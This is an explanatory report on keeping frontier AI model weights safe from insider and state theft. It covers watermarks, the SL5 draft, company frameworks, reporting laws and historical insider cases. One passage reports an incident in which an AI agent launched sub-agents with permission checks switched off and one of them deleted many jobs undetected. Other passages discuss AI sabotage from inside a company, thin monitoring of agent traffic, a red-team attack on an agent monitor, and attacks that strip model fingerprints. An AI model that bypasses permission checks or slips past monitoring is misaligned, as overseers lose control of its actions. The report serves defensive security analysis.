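If weights leak, watermarks and fingerprints can help the developer trace the copy's source. A watermark is a pattern that the developer adds to the weights without noticeably changing the model's answers. If each custodian's copy has a different watermark, the developer can tell whose copy leaked. A fingerprint is a set of distinctive features that identifies a model, such as patterns in its weights or unusual answers to certain questions. Some fingerprints occur naturally, and others come from deliberate training. A fingerprint shared by every copy can identify the leaked model but not whose copy leaked.

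Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that records when and where a copy was made. Spreading a 128-bit message across randomly chosen weights in one layer of a model took a tenth of a second on a single chip. After they fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the embedded bits had changed, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. They considered this the most attractive of the defences they tested because it needed little compute and worked reasonably well.

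They did not test the watermark against someone trying to remove it, and 1.2 million tokens is a light round of fine-tuning. In 2025 Anshul Nasery and colleagues reported that earlier studies of fingerprints had mostly tested ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning or merging models. Nasery's team designed attacks against ten recent fingerprinting schemes and defeated all ten while keeping the models useful. So marks may identify a careless leaker but are less likely to identify a skilled thief who expects them.

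Marks are also useless until the developer finds the stolen copy. Reading a watermark in the weights usually requires the file itself. Some fingerprints appear in a model's answers, so the developer can check a suspicious public service for them, but not a model that a state runs in secret. If a mark identifies only a server, even a clear match may just narrow the search to everyone who could read the weights on it.

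Watermarks mainly help by deterring leaks, providing evidence for a court case, and helping identify which weakness to fix. Custodians who know a leak could be traced to them have a stronger reason to guard their copies. A watermark cannot delete a stolen copy or stop anyone from running it, and the Mistral model spread despite having one.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft standard, is a non-profit that works with AI companies' security staff, data centre operators and government specialists. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, focuses on measures that take years to prepare. It is a set of additions to an existing US government catalogue of security controls, so organisations that already use the catalogue can see what they would have to change.

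Thiergart and colleagues place the weight enclaves inside a larger air-gapped network, which staff use for research and other internal work. Each enclave has to fit in one building and can't have a direct network link to another enclave. Anything too large for the outflow limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Companies that train one model across several sites would find this very hard to accept, because the sites exchange large amounts of data throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a daily delivery of drives might be enough for some kinds of training, but they call the idea speculative.

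Ordinary parts of the network may connect different sites, including city offices. Each link needs two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. The guarded areas contain no phones, cameras or wireless devices, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Shielded racks must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of 10 billion.

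The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. That leaves chip makers little time to develop the security features, which takes years and must be done before they send a design to the factory. Similarly, IAPS notes that adding security to a finished data centre is harder and more expensive than building it in.

The draft doesn't estimate the cost. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, puts full-scale government-owned SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars. He says no existing facility could both make full use of leading AI systems and defend them from a top-priority state operation. He recommends starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't do the main training. These sites could also protect a model that turns out to be dangerous after training.

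Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable chips will be available in time, whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state, or whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. They also ask whether it means much for a company to certify its own buildings, as the draft allows. Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop on AI data centre security includes talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3.

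### Can anyone keep a working file from a state?

The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion, years to spend on one operation, and access that a state has built up over decades. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought no system could seriously hinder such an attacker.

There are good reasons for that view. A file in daily use has to be readable on some machines, which people install, repair and program. A state can bribe or threaten those people, or tamper with the machines before delivery. Security rules protect only against the threats their writers thought of. IAPS points out that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. A company under commercial pressure might also adopt the cheaper measures, skip the isolation and still call the result SL5.

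Lisa Thiergart, the draft's lead author, said in her 2025 talk *Security* that SL5 was really hard and that the work was probably about three years late, but argued that companies should still try because they could at least make attacks much more expensive. She also acknowledged that the extreme separation of information usual in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Nevo argues for developing the tools now, even if nobody uses them all immediately, because a government that suddenly needed SL5 would otherwise have to wait years for it.

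Weights also have two advantages over most state secrets. They are too large to memorise, which is one reason IAPS calls them "uniquely defensible", and they lose value as other models catch up. Suppose a site has a 90% chance of keeping out a determined state each year, an invented figure that sceptics would say is far too high. It would have an 81% chance of lasting two years, by which time the model may no longer be worth the effort of stealing, but only a 35% chance of lasting ten, which would be unacceptable for a weapon design.

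The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they often have different systems in mind. Thiergart and colleagues designed the draft mainly for a company that uses its best models internally to automate AI research. RAND's SL5 measures exempt models in production from complete isolation, and Thiergart asked in her talk whether a model could answer requests at all under SL5. The case for SL5 is therefore strongest for a few models that a developer keeps in one guarded place. For a model that serves millions of people from many data centres, the sceptics are probably right that a determined state could get the weights, and the developer should plan how to respond if one does.

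## How well do AI companies protect weights today?

Outsiders can't verify how well any leading AI company protects its weights. In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, estimated in her talk *Security* that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, while some developers were much lower. RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, so her estimate implies that most companies were only beginning to protect their weights from their own staff. Thiergart noted that the companies' levels are not public, and her estimate is one well-connected expert's impression from about a year and a half ago.

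The rest of the public evidence consists of promises, companies' reports about themselves and a few outside reviews. Most of it concerns Anthropic, which publishes more about its security than its rivals do. Its gaps are therefore easier to see, but not necessarily larger than theirs.

### Promises about attackers and insiders

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu (now Z.AI) promised to invest in "insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights. The promise set no minimum, so almost any spending would satisfy it. The American companies have published more detailed frameworks, but these don't always cover insiders.

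Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could substantially help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, SL3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that can fully automate it. A Google model could therefore be useful for building weapons without the framework recommending any protection against insiders. Google may do more than the framework recommends, especially since Ding's thefts.

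OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists controls for models that reach its "High" level of capability. It doesn't rank attackers by strength, so readers can't tell whether the controls are meant to stop an engineer who already works with the weights. It calls for regular outside audits, but OpenAI commits to publishing summaries of the findings only where it thinks that appropriate.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 limits access to a high-risk model to a core research team. For the most dangerous models, it promises to protect against hacking and theft only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI's framework of August 2025 aims to stop a "motivated non-state actor". An employee acting alone fits that description, but the phrase leaves unclear whether it covers an employee who can already read the weights.

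DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so it only has to guard those it hasn't yet released. Neither DeepSeek nor Zhipu had published a comparable framework by the end of 2025. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Holding passports would make it harder for foreign rivals to recruit these employees, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from copying the weights.

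| Company and document | Attackers it aims to stop | Insiders | Controls named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 standard (2025) | Most non-state attackers, and state hackers who don't target it specifically | Excludes those with access to systems that process weights | Access limits, monitoring, encryption, decoys and others |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not ranked | No distinction by access | Limited access, strong login checks, encryption, monitoring |
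| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Those at SL2 to SL4, depending on the model | Covered only from SL3 | Those of the matching RAND level |
| Meta, February 2025 | Not ranked | Small team with access | General protection against hacking and theft |
| xAI, August 2025 | Motivated non-state actors | Unclear | General security standards |
| DeepSeek | No published commitment | No published commitment | None published |

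Companies revise these documents often, so the dates in the table matter. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

### Anthropic's exception for insiders

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Until May 2025, the only insiders that the ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated" ones whom a state had compromised. On 14 May, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) widened this exclusion.

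The new version still listed "internal employees" among the attackers it covered, but a footnote limited this to "basic insider risk", meaning risk from insiders without any access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process weights. Anthropic excluded from the standard "sophisticated" insiders, who have access to those systems or can request it for a limited time, and any insider whom a state had compromised.

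These labels are misleading because they describe access, not skill. A junior engineer who can request an hour on a system with the weights counts as sophisticated, even though a far more skilled hacker in the marketing department counts as basic. The standard therefore isn't meant to stop the people who could copy the file most easily. It is also unclear how the definition applies to a cloud host's technicians, who may control a machine without ever having permission to read the weights on it.

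Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog, reproduced in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Its weapons concern was that many people could get an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets a model to ignore its safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model didn't significantly affect the risk. For models that automate junior research work, it was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require stealing weights.

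The argument about jailbreaks works best if the thief sells to one buyer who keeps the model private. It is weaker if the thief posts the file online, since Anthropic can fix a jailbreak but can't fix copies on other people's machines. The argument about the small number of employees depends on a number Anthropic hasn't published. At the invented rate used earlier, 50 such employees would mean about a 5% chance of theft each year.

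Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that the company released Claude Opus 4 under the new protections later that month, so it narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it. The timing invites suspicion but doesn't show that the reasons were insincere. Several of Anthropic's controls still apply to the insiders covered by the exception, though Anthropic doesn't claim that those controls would be enough.

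Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In the current version, in force since July, Anthropic plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as ASL-3 but recommends much stronger ones for the whole industry. It recommends security roughly at SL4 for a model that could replace world-leading weapons specialists. For a model that could automate AI research, it also recommends controls that prevent even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access from gaining significant help in causing a catastrophe. It says these controls should bind everyone, including the chief executive.

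Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if all its competitors have strong safeguards and it doesn't. Outside those situations, Anthropic hasn't promised to follow the recommendation for stricter treatment of insiders.

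### What Anthropic reports about its own security

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 still puts sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3, along with states that use previously unknown software flaws, according to a security blog's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic says that no leading developer, itself included, can currently stop either group. Its admission about itself is credible because it is embarrassing, and its claim about rivals is plausible, though Anthropic can't inspect their systems.

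The Risk Report lists ten controls, including outflow limits, two-person approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, central monitoring, and hourly re-login for privileged cloud users. Other controls let only approved programs run and reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations. Several of these match RAND's measures for SL3. However, Anthropic redacted its caveats to six of the ten without identifying which six, so readers can't be sure that any particular control is free of serious gaps.

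In one incident Anthropic disclosed, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. No alarm went off, and Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. It has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents, but rud.is reports that after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Nobody stole anything, but a thief with the same access might not have left such an obvious sign.

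Even where monitoring exists, it can be thin. Anthropic's monitors examined only 0.2% of one kind of internal AI traffic, which included the traffic behind the cyber incidents it reported. If the monitor picks calls independently, then:

chance that it examines at least one of 50 calls = 1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 10%

A person who copies files without an AI agent wouldn't appear in this traffic, so the calculation applies mainly to insiders who use one.

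Another incident involved a key that let contractors at data-labelling vendors use several models, including Mythos Preview, for roughly two weeks in April 2026. This is probably the incident that became public through the Discord group. Anthropic says it contained the problem within 90 minutes of discovering it, but the discovery took much longer. It also says that nobody accessed any weights.

Anthropic also expects weights to become harder to protect, partly because its measures against distillation make theft more attractive. It is adding computing sites whose security varies, and it thinks attackers are improving faster than defences.

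Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets public goals on which the company grades itself. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027. It would then use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. By July 2027 it hopes to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements, to which it added the physical security of data centres in October 2026. It calls these goals ambitious and doesn't treat them as firm commitments. The record-keeping goal suggests that a company with unusually detailed safety policies still lacked complete records of its most sensitive work in late 2026.

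Anthropic's most ambitious security project shows how difficult the higher security levels are to reach. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, and postponed the first stage of a trial by four and a half months, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It did little on the matching physical controls because it prioritized other work. Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, which seems generous because the original plan included those controls.

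### OpenAI's insider-risk team

In 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed members of its insider-risk team, whose job was to stop model weights and other secrets from leaving the company. Zafar relayed the story in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, which probably dates from after mid-June because it mentions a defence department contract OpenAI received that month. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals and said it needed to adapt the team to the wider range of threats it faced as it grew.

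The answer fits either a weaker team or a better one. Zafar's article doesn't report how many people were dismissed or who took over their work. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was also tightening security by limiting how many employees knew about sensitive projects, adding fingerprint checks, keeping some technology on offline computers and blocking outgoing connections unless somebody had approved them. These measures are relevant to insiders and suggest that the company was taking the problem seriously, although the reports don't show how well any of them work. Changes in staffing are a poor measure of security, because a small team with good software can accomplish more than a large one.

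### How much outsiders have checked

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic expected three independent checks of its ASL-3 security: a review of its threat analysis, an audit of a sample of its controls, and attacks by well-known outside testers. It also expected to need 5 to 10% of its employees in security or related jobs. But it planned to share the audit results only with its management. An audit like this can improve security considerably, but it gives outsiders no way to judge that security.

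The 2026 policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research, by Anthropic's definition, and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but it had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the Trust should at least request one next time. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but that review explicitly excludes the quality of the results.

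Outside reviewers have examined other parts of Anthropic's work closely. The evaluator METR received non-public material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic had inadequately supported its argument that models in early 2026 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. rud.is reports that a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

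So a company can show outsiders sensitive material and let them publish an unfavourable verdict. But nobody has published a comparable test of whether an insider could take the weights of a leading model. Until someone does, the best estimate of any company's security is a range of plausible levels, and how wide that range is depends mostly on how much one trusts the company.

### Legal duties to protect weights

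California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". This is one of the few legal texts that explicitly connect weight security with insiders. But each developer chooses its own standard, so it can comply with weak protection as long as it describes that protection honestly. It may also redact details to protect its security or trade secrets. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

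The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must specify which attackers their security should stop, and these must include insiders. The code also calls for background checks, a register of where the weights are stored, and outside security reviews. It exempts a model from the security requirements if a more capable one is already available for download. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety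 chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

A US export rule from January 2025, since abandoned, would have restricted where companies could store the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to Zafar, companies could have kept the weights of the most advanced American models abroad only under tight security. That condition might have improved protection against insiders at foreign sites. The requirement to get an export licence would have done less to prevent insider theft, because someone willing to steal weights is unlikely to apply for a licence.

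Trade-secret and espionage laws punish thieves but leave security largely to the owner. Stealing trade secrets for a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. To sue under federal trade-secret law, a company must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, which gives it some incentive to restrict access. That standard is much lower than what is needed to stop a determined insider. Neither kind of law requires the victim to report anything.

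On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and other news reports. The auditor could examine weight security, but the accord is voluntary and companies would face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

### Who has to report a theft?

| Rule | Who reports | To whom, and how soon | What escapes |
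|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | State Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | Thefts that haven't caused death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Probably the same thefts |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed the safety chapter | EU AI Office, within 5 days for stolen weights | Thefts from companies that didn't sign |
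| US securities rules | Companies with publicly traded shares | Investors, within four business days of judging the incident material | Thefts from private companies, or thefts judged immaterial |

New York's legislature originally passed a wider definition, which counted a theft of weights if it showed an increased risk of serious harm. Amendments in 2026 brought the act closer to California's law and appear to have added the requirement of death or injury.

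Suppose an engineer at a private American company copies the weights of an unreleased model and sells them to a foreign government. The company discovers this a month later, and nobody has been hurt. California law doesn't yet require the company to report the theft, and New York law probably doesn't either. If the company signed the EU code and the model falls under EU law, it has to tell the AI Office in Brussels within five days. It could legally hide the theft from the FBI, though it would probably report it if it wanted the thief arrested.

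The duty to report stolen weights should not depend on harm, because governments can do the most in the first days after a theft, when they may still be able to arrest the thief, warn other companies or find the buyer. In its June policy proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) suggests counting any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. This would close the gap in the state laws and add little reporting work, since such thefts should be rare.

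Even with a better definition, a company with poor logs would have less to report than one with good logs, because all these deadlines start when the company discovers or assesses the theft. Requiring companies to record who accessed the weights would make a duty to report thefts much more useful.

### Audits without publishing the defences

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep details of their security secret. A published list of unfixed flaws would help thieves, and even a partial list could show them where to focus. Anthropic gives this as one of its reasons for redacting its Roadmap.

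The case for keeping defences secret is weaker for insiders than for outside hackers, because insiders often know the defences already. Anthropic shares the unredacted Roadmap with all its full-time employees and promises to share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of them. If five auditors also read those reports, the number of readers would grow by at most 2.5%. The auditors would need vetting, and their notes would be worth stealing, but the added risk is small compared with the risk the company already accepts.

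An auditor can also be useful without publishing its full findings. It could state which security level it tested, which sites and kinds of insider the test covered, and whether the company fixed serious flaws within an agreed time. In the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, which began in 2014, approved testers attack the live systems of large financial firms. The details stay private, and the Bank publishes common weaknesses without naming the firms. A similar scheme for AI companies would need to delay publication, because announcing that a developer had failed would direct thieves to it.

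There are harder problems than secrecy. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can pick a lenient one, and existing security standards weren't written for AI training. A test can also be too small to prove much. Suppose that testers with real employee credentials make *n* independent attempts to reach the weights, and all of them fail. The highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

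highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Ten failed attempts rule out only success rates above about 26%, and 50 failed attempts rule out rates above about 6%. Both figures assume that the testers are as capable and patient as a real thief. A single successful attempt would show that insiders can get to the weights, so this kind of audit is much better at showing that a company is below SL3 than at confirming that the company has reached SL3.

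## How does weight theft compare with other thefts by insiders?

Among well-documented insider cases, the 2016 theft of the CIA's hacking tools is probably the closest match to a theft of model weights. An employee copied a large store of files, leaving the originals in place, and the agency learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the copies. Theft of enriched uranium is another natural comparison. It is useful for planning some safeguards but a poor guide to detection, because an inventory check can reveal missing uranium but not a copied file.

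Insider thefts can be compared on six points: whether the thief can copy the asset, whether the owner notices the loss, how large the asset is, what a buyer needs to use it, how fast it loses value, and whether the owner can get it back. A thief can make a perfect copy of a leading closed model's weights, and the owner may never notice. The weights take up terabytes, or perhaps a quarter of that after compression. A buyer needs dozens of linked chips and some engineers to run them. The weights lose value as open models catch up, which takes about a year, and the owner cannot get the copy back.

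### The CIA's hacking tools

Joshua Schulte was a software developer in the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which writes programs for breaking into foreign computers and phones. In March 2017 WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents, began releasing material about these programs under the name Vault 7. In 2020 a jury failed to agree on the main charges against Schulte over the leak, but a second jury convicted him in 2022. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered his possession of child sexual abuse images.

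According to the Justice Department, Schulte had fallen out with a colleague and moved to another branch, where he used his administrator powers to give himself access to a project he had left. His managers noticed, warned him and took those powers away within weeks. But this didn't end an administrator session he had already opened on one server, and he used it to copy backups of the tool archive.

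Most of what outsiders know about the network comes from the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an internal review that Senator Ron Wyden published in redacted form in 2020. The reviewers called the centre's everyday security "woefully lax". Staff shared administrator passwords, there were no effective controls on removable drives, and users had indefinite access to old data. Yet the network was officially certified and met every agency requirement at the time.

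The CIA monitored its main office network much more closely than the "mission systems" run by individual units, which wanted speed and freedom and could largely decide how to police their own networks. Nobody was accountable for the security of every system, so the reviewers recommended giving one officer that responsibility. An AI company could easily develop the same gap if its IT department watches the office laptops while research teams run the clusters that hold the weights.

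The CIA lacked adequate records of what users did, so it could only estimate that Schulte took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. For the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example, that range would run from less than a tenth of one copy to 17 full copies.

Despite its long experience with moles, the agency also didn't notice the theft of some of its most sensitive files until WikiLeaks announced it. The reviewers wrote that if someone had stolen the data for a foreign state and kept it private, "we might still be unaware of the loss". This is some of the best evidence that the lack of publicly known weight thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened.

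The size of the files may have helped a little to protect them. The reviewers judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which held the final versions of the tools. They reasoned that the folder was better protected, that its several terabytes were harder to export, and that WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when newer ones would have been easier to use. Nobody can separate the effect of size from that of the better protection, but the case gives some support to RAND's view that large files favour the defender.

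Schulte gave the files to a publisher rather than selling them, and prosecutors said he acted out of anger at the CIA. Publication made the tools less useful to everyone, including the agency, because software makers could study the material and fix the flaws that the tools relied on. Model weights would remain just as useful after publication, however many people downloaded them. An angry insider may therefore do the public more harm by publishing weights than by publishing hacking tools.

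Poor records also gave the defence an argument. Schulte's lawyers said security was so bad that hundreds of employees or contractors could have had access to the same information, according to ITPro's *CIA Vault 7 leak blamed on "woefully lax" attitude to cyber security*. He was still convicted at his second trial, but a company with similarly poor logs might struggle to show a court which of its engineers had copied a file.

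Two lessons apply directly to AI companies. When a company removes someone's access, it should end all of that person's open sessions and check the backups they could reach. It should also prepare for a loss. The reviewers found that the centre had concentrated on building tools and had not prepared to limit the damage if the tools became public. An AI developer has fewer ways to limit the damage, but it can at least decide beforehand whom to warn and how to search for the stolen copy.

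### Chip-process secrets at TSMC

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes advanced chips for Nvidia, Apple and others. Chen Li-ming worked there as an engineer before joining the marketing department of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese firm that supplies TSMC with chipmaking equipment. Taipei Times (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, he repeatedly asked two engineers still at TSMC for trade secrets between mid-2023 and the first half of 2025. Prosecutors said Tokyo Electron reproduced the material and used it to improve its etching machines, hoping to supply them for TSMC's new 2-nanometre production process.

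TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated, and filed a complaint in July 2025. On 27 April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison. It gave the two engineers three and two years, and another TSMC engineer six, according to Taiwan News. A Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended ten-month sentence. The court also fined Tokyo Electron 150 million Taiwan dollars (about $4.8 million), a small sum for a company with annual sales of more than $10 billion, but suspended enforcement for three years.

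Chen's sentence is about ten times as long as Linwei Ding's, partly because the Taiwanese court applied the national security act (AP, 2026), while Ding's remaining convictions are for ordinary trade-secret theft. Chen worked for a supplier from a friendly country, so a heavy sentence doesn't always require spying for a hostile government.

The secrets reached their user without a broker or a sale, because Chen's employer could use them itself. The court found that he had wanted to do well in his job, according to AFP's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026). His former colleagues had legitimate access and knew him, and he had a reason to ask. TSMC presumably closed Chen's account when he left, but he could still phone people who had access. AI engineers also move often between rival developers, cloud companies and suppliers, so training on how to recognise a recruiter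 should cover friendly requests from former colleagues.

Tokyo Electron, which had received TSMC's secrets, wanted to sell machines to TSMC, so TSMC could punish it commercially as well as in court. A victim of weight theft may lack this advantage, because an AI developer has no commercial leverage over a foreign intelligence agency.

The stolen process secrets were much smaller than model weights, and a fragment of them was more useful. A single page of settings can help an engineer who already builds etching machines, and a phone can photograph a page. If one photograph of a screen could capture 3,000 bytes of weights, a thief would need more than 600 million photographs to copy a 2-terabyte file. Banning phones near screens is therefore a sensible way to protect process secrets but adds little protection for the weights themselves.

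Chip-process secrets have few potential buyers, because a buyer needs a factory or a business that supplies one. In this case, the secrets were most useful before TSMC chose its equipment. A chip process stops being the newest within a few years, so its secrets probably lose value more slowly than a leading AI model does.

### Customer records at Coinbase

In May 2025 Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, announced that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer-support agents. The agents copied data on fewer than 1% of the customers who trade each month, according to the company's statement in Security Affairs' *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt*. The criminals wanted a list of customers they could trick into handing over their cryptocurrency by posing as Coinbase.

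The criminals also demanded $20 million to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. Fortune (2025) reported that Coinbase estimated the cost of repairs and reimbursements at $180 million to $400 million, or 9 to 20 times the ransom. Even so, refusing was probably right, because the criminals could have taken the money and kept a copy. A developer whose weights are stolen would face the same problem.

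Some of the agents worked for TaskUs, an outsourcing company. Fortune (2025) linked the agents' low wages to their willingness to take bribes. TaskUs said that two people had illegally accessed a client's data, and that it believed they were recruited as part of a larger criminal campaign that also affected other firms serving the same client. TaskUs dismissed staff in January, less than a month after Coinbase discovered the theft.

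The companies still disagree about how far the scheme went. In September, Fortune (2025) reported that TaskUs disputed allegations of a wider ring among its staff and claimed, without giving details, that Coinbase employees had also taken part. Coinbase ended its contract with TaskUs. In December, Coinbase's chief executive said that a former support agent had been arrested in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

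The safeguard that failed was the one limiting support agents to the records their tasks required. BeyondMachines' *Coinbase reports data breach caused by support agents* states that in the months before the ransom demand, the exchange's own monitoring had detected staff opening data without a business reason. Monitoring therefore caught the insiders much faster than at the CIA, but only after they had copied something. A tool that opened a customer's file only when that customer had an open request would have prevented more of the copying.

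The Coinbase theft is the clearest case here of outsiders recruiting insiders for cash. Senior AI researchers earn far more than Coinbase's support agents and may own shares, so the agents are more comparable to some of an AI company's contractors, such as data labellers or the people who replace failed parts in a data centre. A company that worries only about bribes to its researchers may overlook people who would accept much smaller bribes.

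A criminal can use a single stolen customer record to try to defraud the customer, so the theft of less than 1% of Coinbase's customer records did enormous damage. By contrast, 1% of a weights file won't run as a model. A limit on outgoing data therefore protects weights much better than it protects customer records, provided the thief can't keep collecting pieces until the file is complete. Coinbase could also warn and reimburse its customers, but the people harmed by a stolen AI model may have no connection to its developer and no way of knowing they are at risk.

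### AI know-how that leaves in someone's head

A departing researcher can't memorise a model's weights but can easily remember how the company trained it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights" and define it as techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight can be as small as a trick explained in a few sentences or as large as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.

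Valuable know-how can be easy to steal. Participants in the RAND team's workshop pointed out that somebody could have given away the attention mechanism, the central idea behind today's language models, in a chat at a party. Weights tend to be harder to steal as they become more valuable, because a more capable model is usually a larger file. Some know-how is also visible from outside. Once a company released a model that visibly reasoned before answering, its rivals knew that the approach worked, even though nobody had told them how.

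The researchers identified 44 ways to steal know-how, most of them taken from RAND's earlier work on weights. Six are new, including getting information from former employees, reading over someone's shoulder, and elicitation, which means drawing out secrets in an apparently innocent conversation. Experts considered several methods feasible even for amateurs and worried most about human sources. Only 20 experts took part, but the researchers also checked their assessments against documented cases of espionage and stolen intellectual property, which can show that a method works but not how often it succeeds.

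Know-how loses value when others find the same method or a better one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That allows a rough estimate of how long a secret method keeps its owner ahead:

lead in months ≈ 8 × log₂(factor by which the method cuts computing needs)

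A method that halves the computing power needed equals about eight months of ordinary progress, and one that cuts it to a quarter equals about sixteen. The estimate assumes that rivals continue at the historical pace and don't discover the method themselves. It also assumes smooth progress, although the researchers note that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

A thief who lacks the chips, data or engineers to use a training method can still pass it to someone who has them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list resale to a better-equipped party as a risk. They give no example of such a sale. A thief can probably make money more easily by taking a job, because a new employer can reward an engineer's knowledge with a salary without ever mentioning the method.

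The main defence is to divide the knowledge among groups, so that few people know the whole method. Suppose 40 people know a complete method and each has a 0.1% chance of passing it on in a year. The chance that at least one does is about 3.9%. If the company instead splits the method into four parts, with ten different people knowing each, a buyer needs someone from every group, and the chance falls to about one in 100 million. This estimate generously assumes that everyone decides independently and that a single part is worthless.

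Someone still has to combine the parts of the method. If three managers know all of it, the chance that at least one of them passes it on is about 0.3%, and the protection among everyone else hardly matters. This is a problem for RAND's strictest level for know-how, which allows nobody to work in more than one of the most sensitive groups. The researchers acknowledge that such separation is particularly hard in AI, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

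Strong protection for know-how also intrudes much further into employees' lives than strong protection for weights. At the fourth of RAND's five levels, a company would require staff to take holidays and rotate jobs, partly because irregularities tend to surface when the usual person is away. It would also restrict foreign travel and review publications. The fifth level adds living quarters on site and bans remote work on the protected methods. A company can avoid much of this for weights by guarding the servers instead of the researchers, which is a good reason to decide separately how well to protect weights and know-how.

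### The British Museum's poorly catalogued stores

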